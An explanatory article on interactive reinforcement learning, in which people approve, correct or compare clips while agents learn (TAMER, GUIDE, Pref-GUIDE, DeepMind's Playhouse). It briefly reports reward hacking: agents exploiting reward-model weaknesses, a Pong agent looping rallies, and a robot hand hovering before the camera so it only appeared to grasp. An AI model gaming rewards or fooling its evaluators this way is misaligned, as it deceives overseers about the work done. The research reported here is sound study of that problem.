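# Interactive training of AI agents: how human trainers and learning agents depend on each other during play

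## The training loop and what each side needs from the other

Interactive training is a family of methods in which people take part while an AI agent is learning. An agent here is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and learns from what follows. It practises in a video game, in a simulated house or at a robot's workbench, while people watch, judge, correct or join in. "Play" here means any such episode, whether or not the setting is a game.

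Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error rather than by studying correct answers. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The person who judges, guides or corrects the agent during this process is its trainer.

### Once round the loop

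*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a small world that can serve as a maze of square cells where an agent looks for treasure. The agent receives a reward of +1 at the goal cell, −200 at each lava pit and 0 at every other cell.

Each turn of the loop starts with a situation, here the cell where the agent stands. The agent takes an action, a step up, down, left or right, according to its policy, which is its current rule for choosing an action in each situation. At first the policy is little more than guessing. The agent moves to a new cell and receives a reward. The trainer watches the step on a screen that shows the whole maze, and knows that the treasure lies to the east. The trainer may press a "good" button after a step east, hint at which corridor to try, or correct the agent at the controls. The learning algorithm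 then changes the policy so that a step east from that cell becomes more likely, and the next turn begins.

Abel and colleagues place a program between the human, the agent and the maze. The human can use it to alter the situation the agent observes, the action that reaches the maze, or the reward that comes back. For instance, when the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the step, leaves the agent in its old cell and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The agent never falls in, and it becomes less likely to try that step again. In their experiments, they used programs in place of the human because a live person would have had an enormous amount of work and slowed the training down.

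To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of what each step is worth, including steps that pay nothing themselves. This is the action value, or Q: the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the standard formula, which, written out term by term, is

Q(s, a) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

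Here s is the situation, a is the action, R₀ is the reward for that action, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps, which the agent chooses by its policy. E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a treasure with a reward of 1 lies three steps east. The first step east brings no immediate reward, but its action value is 0.9² × 1, or 0.81. A step west that begins an eleven-step detour to the same treasure has a value of about 0.35. By comparing these values, the agent can pick the right direction while the treasure is still out of sight.

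Such numbers are hard to get at first because the maze has a sparse reward, one that comes only on rare events such as reaching the goal. Until the agent has found the treasure once, a promising corridor and a dead end both give zero reward. So the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. If reaching the treasure takes twenty particular moves in a row, an agent that picks among four directions at random has about one chance in a trillion of making them per attempt. A trainer who presses "good" when the agent is halfway there gives the learning algorithm feedback long before the agent finds the treasure.

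### Why neither side can do the work alone

A designer can define success in the maze in one line, but many goals have no such formula. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of a request "to set a cup down near you". A formula for success would have to handle every way of phrasing the request and every way of fulfilling it, ignore the cup's colour, and define "near". The team also trained agents on hand-written success checks for simple tasks in a simulated house. Those agents did well on the scripted tasks but struggled when interacting with people. If a formula only approximates the intention, an agent may also maximise it without doing what anyone wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this risk with the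 example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

The problem persists in much more capable agents. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays commercial video games with keyboard and mouse. The paper notes that reinforcement learning had largely avoided the questions of which goal to pursue and how to measure progress towards it. When a game displays a message on completing a task, a program can check for that message. For tasks where such a check was hard to write, people judged videos of the agent, with five raters per video because raters do not always agree.

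People who can recognise success often cannot demonstrate it for the agent to copy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human one. A person can recognise a good backflip by such a robot without being able to steer it through one, so the agent has to find the movement through its own trials. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could spend pressing a button to give feedback.

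The solution was a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgements and supplies the reward in the person's place. The agent plays, people compare short clips of its behaviour, the reward model adjusts to fit their comparisons, and its predictions become the reward for more play. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and teaching the backflip took about an hour of their time.

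Such small amounts of feedback are not always enough. For open-ended requests in the simulated house, the Interactive Agents Team collected 5.1 million marks from human raters on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 30,000 hours of play. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), an earlier report on the same simulated house, says that human reinforcement alone cannot feasibly train an agent that starts out behaving at random without an enormous number of fast interactions. The researchers therefore had their agents imitate recorded human behaviour first, partly because they expected people to be more willing to keep interacting with an agent that showed some competence.

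Other models have since taken over some of the human trainers' work. In one experiment with *SIMA 2*, Google's Gemini model proposed the tasks and scored the attempts, and the agent learned new skills in a world it had not seen before. The process still relied on earlier human input, since human play made up most of the agent's training data and the team used human judgements of recorded play to calibrate reward models.

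### Five ways to divide the work

Each pass through the loop involves a goal, an actor, a judgement, and a decision about when the human and agent interact. The table shows how the human and agent usually divide these responsibilities in five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the goal | Who acts | Who judges | Who decides when to interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live approval | Trainer | Agent | Trainer, during play | Trainer |
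| Judgement of recordings | Whoever writes the task or gives the instruction | Agent | Raters afterwards, then a reward model that predicts their judgements | A program that picks clips, or a rater who picks moments |
| Guided exploration | Designer, through the reward built into the environment | Agent, with hints or examples from the trainer | The environment's reward | Usually the trainer |
| Takeover | Designer or trainer | Agent, and the trainer during an intervention | Trainer, by stepping in; in some systems the environment's reward as well | Usually the trainer |
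| Shared task | Designer of the task, for both players | Agent and person together | The score of the task | Both, move by move |

Guided exploration, unlike live approval, uses the environment's own reward. According to *CueLearner* (2025), this reduces the amount of human data the agent needs, while the trainer can still steer or bias the learning. In takeover, the trainer intervenes by taking the controls and later handing them back. The agent could in principle decide when it needs help, but *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, finds that in most current approaches the human decides, for example when a robot strays into an unsafe area.

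The kind of message differs too. Evaluative feedback such as "Good" rates the agent's behaviour without specifying an alternative, while corrective feedback such as "Turn left here" specifies what to do. Feedback may also concern a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating such signals as interchangeable. Real projects often combine rows of the table. In DeepMind's simulated house, one person gave the instructions and raters marked recordings afterwards. In some episodes, a second person took control of the agent's body when the agent was failing, then returned control to the agent.

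### Coactive design

Coactive design, a method for building human-robot teams, starts by asking what each party needs from the other to do its part. A list of who does what leaves this out. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Delft University of Technology, among others, developed the method as an alternative to the older habit of asking how autonomous a machine is.

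The practice of ranking machines by autonomy goes back to a 1978 study of undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, usually condensed into a ten-step scale. The scale runs from the human making every decision unaided to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the human. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object that the scale conflates two senses of autonomy, doing a job without help and being free from outside control. A machine in the middle of the scale may be able to do all of the work itself but need permission to start. Autonomy also depends on how the task is defined. A driverless car that completes a set course is fully autonomous on that course but cannot fetch groceries. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for a single decision, and later researchers extended it to whole activities.

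The objection most relevant to training is that changing one party's role also changes the other's. Suppose a computer used to list its options and wait for the human to ask for a choice, and now chooses by itself. It has moved up the scale, but the human no longer sees the options and has lost a chance to steer, and the scale does not measure either loss. Similarly, an agent in the maze that picks every step unaided looks highly autonomous, but if its only reward is the trainer's approval, it relies on the trainer for everything it will learn about treasure. Johnson and colleagues still consider some independence a precondition of working together.

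*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines a party as dependent when it lacks some capacity (knowledge, skill, ability or resources) that it needs to do an activity competently. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is required, or "hard", if the work cannot go ahead without the relationship. It is opportunistic, or "soft", if either party could manage alone but the work goes better with help, such as a warning or a mention that someone is running late. In a maze where only the trainer supplies reward, the agent's dependence on the trainer is required. It is opportunistic if the maze itself gives a reward of +1 for the treasure and the trainer's hints only shorten the search.

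Opportunistic dependencies are easy to neglect because the task can be completed without them. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, paired people with trained agents in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The agents failed to take up 70 to 98 per cent of the human players' attempts to cooperate in a kitchen that one player could run alone, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in a kitchen that needed both players.

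Remedies also create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gains a guide dog and then needs to control where it goes. Similarly, a reward model makes up for the trainer's lack of time, but someone then has to keep it accurate. Christiano's group found that fresh comparisons during training stopped the agent from exploiting the model's weaknesses.

To support such relationships, a designer has to provide observability, predictability and directability in both directions. Observability means each party can see and interpret what matters about the other's state, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it, and takes the other's likely actions into account. Directability means each can influence the other's behaviour by command, suggestion or warning, and can be influenced in the same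 ways.

The evidence for coactive design comes from a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The team that used the method won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up had 39. In a task where the robot had to pick up a hose, a fully automatic script kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip, so the team let the operator watch, pause and correct each step. Eight of the 50 scripts run in that task still failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. A single contest cannot separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same displays without it.

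Coactive design was made for human-robot teams, and its use for training is an extension. The contest robot did not learn from its operator, whereas training is meant to change the agent. Li already counts coactive design among the patterns for reinforcement learning with people, but faults it for paying too little attention to robustness and security. Meeting the three requirements also does not guarantee a good result. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that it is still contested whether they make an AI a teammate, and cites research in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

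In the maze, the trainer can easily see where the agent is, but it is harder to see what the agent has learned, since an agent that goes east by luck looks just like one that has learned to go east. An arrow in each cell, pointing towards the step with the highest action value, would help. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots in training, one of which learned to clean a small grid of floor tiles over 10,000 episodes. The viewers' estimates of progress rose as the robots improved, but they also credited the robots with goals, knowledge and deliberation. In an earlier, smaller interview study, observers thought an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible" when its reward contained nothing about safety. A trainer who believed this might well withhold a correction the agent needs. *Assessing Policy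 Updates* (2025) adds that researchers have paid less attention to how users can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

Observability also concerns what information reaches the agent. When a trainer's "good" arrives two steps late, the agent has to work out which step it refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. In the lava example, the agent receives a large penalty and remains in the same cell, with no signal that a human stepped in, so it cannot distinguish the intervention from the maze's own behavior.

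A trainer who can predict that the agent will continue east can prepare a hint for the next junction. Exploration makes the agent harder to predict, because it deliberately takes steps with unknown results, and each change of policy may also upset the trainer's expectations. The agent, in turn, depends on the trainer to keep consistent standards, because the two signals cancel if the same step earns "good" in the morning and "bad" in the afternoon. It is uncertain how much an agent's predictability matters in practice, since *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) found little empirical work on its effects in human-AI teams.

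The trainer directs the agent through rewards, hints and the controls. The agent's side can also direct the trainer by choosing what the trainer looks at. For example, it might show two routes through the maze and ask which is better. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs of clips for which the predictions of several versions of the reward model differed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. Johnson and colleagues ask designers for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships they need, rather than as much as possible. Too much observability can be a problem, for example, because a trainer shown four action values in every cell of a large maze could easily miss the one wrong turn that matters.

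## Live approval and disapproval while the agent acts

When a trainer presses "good" or "bad" while an agent acts, each press reaches the agent as a single number, some time after the action that prompted it. The learning algorithm must interpret the number and determine which action it refers to. Researchers have developed several methods for doing both since 2008, and the choice of method affects how much an agent can learn from a few minutes with an untrained person.

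### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, gave live approval its best-known form. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent receives no reward from its environment. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), an estimate of the feedback the trainer would give for action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

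Suppose all four estimates are 0 at some junction in the maze and the agent goes west. The trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1. The algorithm had predicted 0, so it moves the estimate for west part of the way toward −1, say to −0.2. West now has the lowest estimate, so the agent tries another direction on its next visit. If it goes east and the trainer presses "good", the estimate for east rises to 0.2 and the agent will keep going east from there. The model bases its estimates on features of the situation, so one key press also shifts the estimates for similar junctions.

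In this scheme, disapproval makes the agent explore, because an action that the trainer keeps marking as bad eventually ranks below some alternative. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that this was enough in their two games, but warned that an agent needs another way to explore if there are good actions the trainer does not know about. The agent does not update its model when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may be satisfied and have left.

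The rule for choosing actions is deliberately short-sighted. It counts only the feedback for the next action, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in the formula for action value. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already thought about the long run. Someone who can see the whole maze approves of the first step east because it leads to the treasure, so the approval contains information that an ordinary learner has to work out from many trials. Adding up future approval could even do harm. If a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the treasure and nothing for steps away from it, an agent that maximised the total could step east and west repeatedly until time ran out, since reaching the treasure would stop the approval.

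The drawback is that a TAMER agent relies entirely on its trainer's foresight. If the trainer approves of a corridor that leads to a dead end, the agent has no other signal to correct the mistake. Trainers also raise their standards as the agent improves, so the function the agent is trying to learn keeps changing. *TAMER* described this problem many years before it came up again.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, classifies TAMER as reward replacement and treats the difference between human feedback and an ordinary task reward as the main theoretical lesson of this family of methods. Some related methods treat feedback as advice about the policy, and one, COACH, accounts for how a trainer's judgement depends on the agent's current behaviour.

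Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers, some of whom could not program. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The other learning methods cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, although a discarded variant of one had briefly reached about 42. After thousands of games, the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

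The second game was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Nineteen people trained agents, which on average did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes and comparably after that. The five weakest trainers' agents did somewhat worse than that learner. Live approval produced a decent player very quickly, and Knox and Stone suggested leaving the fine-tuning to the environment's reward when one exists.

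### Deep TAMER

TAMER's original model was linear and relied on features that a designer had chosen, such as the shape of the Tetris stack. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from the screen itself. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where two consecutive images contain 51,200 numbers. A trainer supplies only about one signal for every 25 time steps, which is very little data for fitting a large network.

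They dealt with the shortage in two ways. Before the session, the network learned from random play to compress each pair of images to 100 numbers, which left only a small network to train with the human. The program also stored every piece of feedback, together with the actions it might refer to, so the agent could learn many times from each of the roughly 1,000 signals produced in a 15-minute session.

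Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and nor did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same time. Published results for such algorithms were also poor, even after days of training.

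Warnell and colleagues tested the method only on Bowling, which favors it somewhat because people judge the game better than they play it. Almost anyone can count fallen pins, but aiming the ball is hard.

### Which action did the trainer mean?

Suppose an agent acts five times a second and the trainer presses "bad" at 10.0 seconds. The trainer is almost certainly responding to an earlier action, because it takes time to notice a mistake, judge it and move a finger.

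Deep TAMER spreads the judgement over everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the key press. Here that means from 6.0 to 9.8 seconds, and 3.8 seconds at five actions a second makes 19 actions. The weight of each action is the assumed probability that the trainer meant it:

w = ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t_f − t_e to t_f − t_s

In this formula, t_f is the time of the feedback, t_s and t_e are when the action began and ended, and f describes how long trainers are likely to take to respond. Deep TAMER makes f flat across the window, so each of the 19 actions has a weight of 0.2/3.8, or about 5 per cent. A fixed shift of one second is much simpler and assigns the whole judgement to the action at 9.0 seconds.

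The window will nearly always contain the bad action, but 18 other actions, some of which may have been good, get blamed too. Much of this error averages out over many key presses, because the bad action appears in nearly every window while its neighbours vary. However, a harmless action that regularly comes just before the mistake will keep being blamed.

The fixed shift assigns all the feedback to the right action if the guess about the delay is right. But a trainer who takes 1.6 seconds to respond was judging the action at 8.4 seconds, and the shift assigns the blame to an action three steps later, which may well be the agent's attempt to recover. More feedback does not correct this error, because a slow trainer is likely to be slow every time.

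The right choice depends on the task as well as the person. In Bowling, Warnell and colleagues found that trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Their flat window gave better results than an earlier curve that assumes much quicker reactions. This is expected, because the earlier curve puts only about 1 per cent of its weight on anything more than two seconds old. Shifting the feedback back by one second would have missed the throw.

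Ignoring the delay in a trainer's feedback can cancel the benefit of that feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a small maze, with programs simulating the trainers. An agent that added immediate feedback to the maze's reward learned faster than an agent with no trainer. This advantage disappeared when most of the feedback arrived one or two steps late and the agent did not correct for the delay.

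There is less evidence on how wide the window should be. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which applies human feedback to recorded data, reports success rates of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.76 for windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. Each window had only five training runs, and the spread around each rate was more than 0.4, so the trend may be due to chance. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that agents also learn less when a person takes over the controls late, so delay is a problem for more than key presses.

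### GUIDE

An agent that learns only from a trainer's approval stops improving when the trainer leaves. In simulated experiments by Arakawa and colleagues, Deep TAMER stagnated once feedback stopped after 30 episodes. Their own agent kept two models, one for the trainer's feedback and one for the environment's reward, and chose actions by a weighted sum of both. The weight on the trainer's model shrank a little at every step, so the agent followed the trainer early on and later kept improving on its own.

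*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) combined the two sources more directly and tested the result on a larger group of real people. While watching the game, the trainer hovers the mouse over a scale from bad to good in a window beside it, which gives a score for every decision the agent makes. Zhang and colleagues argue that buttons distract the trainer and lose all the ratings between "good" and "bad". The program shifts all the scores back by a fixed delay, one second in two maze games and two seconds in Bowling. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays by trying the system on themselves.

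Constant scoring makes a fixed delay less risky than it is with single key presses, because scores a fraction of a second apart tend to be similar. It also leaves no gaps in the feedback, so when the trainer looks away, a mouse resting on the scale may keep sending its last value. In TAMER, a trainer who looks away sends nothing.

The reward at each step is the trainer's score plus the environment's reward:

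r = r(human) + r(environment)

In the game Find Treasure, the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for finding the treasure. Its reward for a step is the game's points plus the trainer's feedback. If the trainer gives +0.6 for a step into an unexplored corridor, the reward is −0.4, and if the trainer gives −0.5 for a step back towards the start, the reward is −1.5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called DDPG learns action values from these sums, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

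Unlike in TAMER, where the agent considers only immediate approval, the agent now adds up approval over time, so it may collect praise instead of finishing the task. A penalty for each step discourages this, but a trainer who gives full approval at every step, on a scale from −1 to 1, exactly cancels the penalty.

While the person guides the agent, a second network learns to predict the person's scores from the situation and the action. When the person stops, this simulated trainer provides the scores and training continues. To keep the network from merely memorising the session, the program sets aside one in five stretches of play as a check. The design assumes that a trainer always gives the same score to the same behaviour.

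### What 50 untrained people achieved

Earlier studies of live feedback mostly had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the games and asked them to judge how well the agent was doing. The experiments ran on CREW, a platform that Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had built for research on people and AI agents working together. Many people can use CREW in separate sessions at once, which made it possible to test 50 participants within a week. Participants can use buttons or the hovering scale, or control the agent directly, and the platform can record their eye movements and brain activity.

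The participants trained agents in three games. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it has 15 seconds per attempt to search a maze, and it sees only the parts it has already uncovered. In Hide-and-Seek, it chases a scripted opponent through a similar maze. People guided the agent for 10 minutes, although a later description of the same data gives five minutes for Bowling. The simulated trainer then took over for another 10 minutes. The researchers tested the maze agents at regular intervals on 100 attempts in mazes the agents had not seen in training.

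In the two maze games, agents with a trainer succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than agents using the same learning algorithm without one, and matched their performance in half the time. The difference was slight in Bowling, where the agent gets a reward after every roll and can already learn a good deal from it.

GUIDE's margin over an updated version of Deep TAMER was larger, up to 40 points for all 50 trainers and up to 50 points for the 15 who had done best on a set of cognitive tests. That comparison is harder to interpret because the Deep TAMER agents received button presses instead of hovering, used a window instead of a fixed shift, and had no access to the game's reward. Any of these differences could account for the gap. However, the result is consistent with a separate benchmark in *CREW*, where the updated Deep TAMER did well in Bowling and Find Treasure but no better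 than ordinary reinforcement learning in Hide-and-Seek.

Part of the benefit seems to come from broader exploration. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the maze the agent had uncovered at each point in an attempt at Find Treasure. After two minutes of feedback, guided agents uncovered the maze faster than unguided ones, which caught up later in training. The guided agents in this comparison came from the 15 trainers with the best test scores, so a typical trainer may have a smaller effect.

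Those scores came from six short tests that each participant took beforehand: lining up objects by eye, reaction speed, predicting how a ball will move, rotating shapes in the mind, fitting shapes together and recognising a maze from a video. People who ranked higher overall trained better agents (p = 0.001), and the two shape tests were the best predictors. Participants with faster reactions tended to get better results in Hide-and-Seek, where the scene changes fast.

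At least part of the difference between trainers may come from the fixed delay rather than from teaching ability. The researchers set the delay from their own reactions, so the judgements of anyone much slower would have been credited to the wrong moments, however sound they were. A short calibration for each trainer would show how much this matters.

There is less evidence for the simulated trainer than for the live one. Zhang and colleagues showed examples in which it gave sensible scores to play it had not seen, but they list as an open question how it interprets the agent's behaviour.

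### Pref-GUIDE

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalyzed the recordings from the 50 trainers and found that the simulated trainer had learned from inconsistent scores. They compared pairs of moments in the same session, at least 100 time steps apart, when the agent was doing nearly the same thing. The same person had often given the two moments very different scores. This inconsistency was clear in the maze games and weaker in Bowling.

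They attribute the scattered scores to trainers becoming more demanding. Trainers approve of wandering about the maze in the first minutes, when any exploration is welcome, but disapprove of it later, when they expect the agent to head for the treasure. Knox and Stone had predicted this moving target. The scatter could also come from lapses of attention or a misjudged delay, and comparing similar moments does not separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a network trained to predict the raw scores will average contradictory numbers.

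Pref-GUIDE therefore discards the absolute scores and keeps only their order over short periods. It takes ten consecutive samples, about five seconds of play, and compares all 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), it records a tie.

Suppose early in the session a trainer gives 0.6 for entering a new corridor and 0.2 for hesitating at its entrance. Eight minutes later the trainer has become stricter and gives 0.0 and −0.4. A network trained on the scores gets both 0.6 and 0.0 as targets for the same behaviour. In both cases, though, the trainer scored entering above hesitating, so comparisons of scores given around the same time are consistent. A reward model trained on such comparisons then replaces GUIDE's simulated trainer after the person has left.

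This corrects for drift within one person but not for a careless or confused trainer. To address that, Ji and Chen added a vote among 50 reward models, one for each person. Each model compares every pair of clips, and the average preference becomes the label used to train a final reward model. A label of 0.8, for instance, means a clear but not unanimous preference.

They tested both versions by continuing to train the agents without people, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. With data from the 15 trainers who had the best test scores, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. With data from all 50 trainers, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, so converting feedback to comparisons helps only if the underlying judgements are good enough. The voting version did best in every condition. In both maze games it beat a reward that experts had written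 by hand to encourage the agent to uncover new ground and then close in on its target. Zhang and colleagues had treated that reward as an upper bound for GUIDE.

With voting, the best-scoring trainers also differed little from the whole group. The 15 people with the highest test scores, 30 per cent of the total, cast between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, so their judgements evidently matched the majority no more often than anyone else's. Pooling everyone's data to train one reward model worked less well in the maze games, probably because people gave contradictory scores.

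The result required more than eight hours of human guidance for one game, ten minutes from each of 50 people, compared with ten minutes in total for GUIDE. Ji and Chen reused existing recordings and did not test how many voters are necessary. They also used the same five-second window and the same margin for everybody, and suggest that a warm-up session could fit both to the individual.

### Feedback without a button

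Hovering a mouse for ten minutes still takes effort, and some researchers have tried to read approval from reactions people have anyway. Arakawa and colleagues used a camera to classify a person's facial expressions as approval or disapproval while a small robot car moved through a maze. The car learned to get through even though the classifier confused the two about 15 per cent of the time.

More recent work uses EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, which shows a characteristic response when a person sees something go wrong. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target among obstacles. Adding reward derived from these responses made the arm learn faster than it did from a sparse reward alone.

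Researchers have not settled how much weight such a signal should get. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports the best results with a high weight of 0.7 on the brain signal, and suggests starting low and raising the weight as the agent learns. Arakawa's group did the opposite and reduced the human signal's weight over time. Both can be sensible. If the environment's reward fully describes the goal, the person is needed only to speed up early learning, but if the goal includes how the person would like the task done, the agent continues to need the human signal.

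Unprompted feedback may also reflect people's feelings more accurately than feedback given on request. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) put people in virtual reality with a robot moving around near them. One group gave feedback when the system asked for it, and another whenever they chose. The volunteered feedback more closely matched people's answers to a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Feedback through a hovering mouse fits neither condition neatly, because the trainer has to give a score at every moment, including the many moments when they have no opinion.

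## Judging recorded play: comparisons and marked moments

A person judging a recording can pause it, rewind it and skip parts they have no opinion about. Reaction time no longer matters, because they can attach a judgement to the exact moment that prompted it. Several people can judge the same episode, and a program can pick out the few seconds most worth judging. The agent also doesn't have to slow down so that a person can follow it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learning to backflip went through about 70 hours of experience while a person spent less than an hour judging clips.

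A live trainer who presses "bad" can change what the agent does a moment later, but someone rating a recording can affect only later play, after a reward model has learned from the rating. By then the agent may behave quite differently from how it did in the recording. The rater also sees only what the camera captured, and often has to work out what somebody else wanted the agent to do.

### The Bradley-Terry model

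Raters often judge recordings by comparing two clips and picking the better one. Reinforcement learning needs numbers, so the choices have to become rewards somehow. The usual tool is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a utility U, a number for how good the option is, and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

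P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in utility into a probability. Two options with equal utilities each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Chess uses Elo ratings to predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

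A reward model begins with more or less arbitrary utilities and adjusts them until the choices people actually made become probable. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

L = −ln σ(U(preferred) − U(other))

The loss is 0.31 if the model already gives the preferred clip a utility 1 point higher than the other clip's, and 1.31 if it gives it one 1 point lower, so the model has to change more in the second case. Adding 10 to every utility would change neither loss. Raters therefore don't have to agree on what counts as a score of 7, the kind of standard that drifted in the live sessions with GUIDE.

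### Pairs of short clips

Christiano and colleagues applied the model to clips of one to two seconds. They defined a clip's utility as the sum of the reward model's predicted rewards for its steps, so judgements of whole clips train a network that can score each step. Raters could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps the predicted chance of any choice between 5 and 95 per cent and reduces the effect of careless clicks on training.

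Most of the raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task, and they took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. With about 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard learner with access to the score, because raters approved of any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run.

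Longer clips gave the reward model more information per judgement but less per second of video. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. Single frames would have required many more comparisons than clips to get the same results.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also tested both methods with a program that knew the true reward in place of the human rater. On the robot tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact scores, probably because rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. So comparisons can help even when the rater makes no mistakes, but the benefit depends on the task.

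Training can go wrong when people judge from a distance. In one test from this work, the reward model learned only from comparisons of early play, and the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, repeating the same rally endlessly. The model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and nobody was judging the agent's new behaviour.

In the other failure OpenAI describes, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters approved, so training gave the agent no incentive to do anything else. More comparisons from the same camera would probably not have helped. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

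### DeepMind's Playhouse

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind developed a much larger system for judging recorded play in the Playhouse, its simulated house. Two players can walk around the house together, handle objects, and talk through a chat window. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions. The other, the solver, follows the instructions or answers the questions.

At first, people played both the setter and the solver. Setters either made up their own tasks or followed a prompt, such as one to ask the other player to hand them something. The first agents learned by imitation from recordings of this play, by predicting what the human solver would do next.

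DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes agents that have not first learned by imitation as almost impossible to interact with, and even harder to give feedback to. A rater cannot mark mistakes in a task the agent never attempts. But imitation treats every moment as equally important, and on a test of placing one object next to another, the agent trained this way stopped improving after about 700,000 updates.

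People then acted as setters for the imitation agents, and raters watched recordings of the sessions from the solver's point of view. The raters could scan back and forth with the mouse and mark any moment of progress or regression. The guidelines in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* use the example of an instruction to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing it on the shelf all count as progress, while picking up something else, wandering into a different room or knocking objects over counts as regression.

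The 5.1 million marks average about 14 per five-minute episode, or one every 21 seconds. Most episodes had only one rater, so the team could seldom compare two people's judgements of the same episode.

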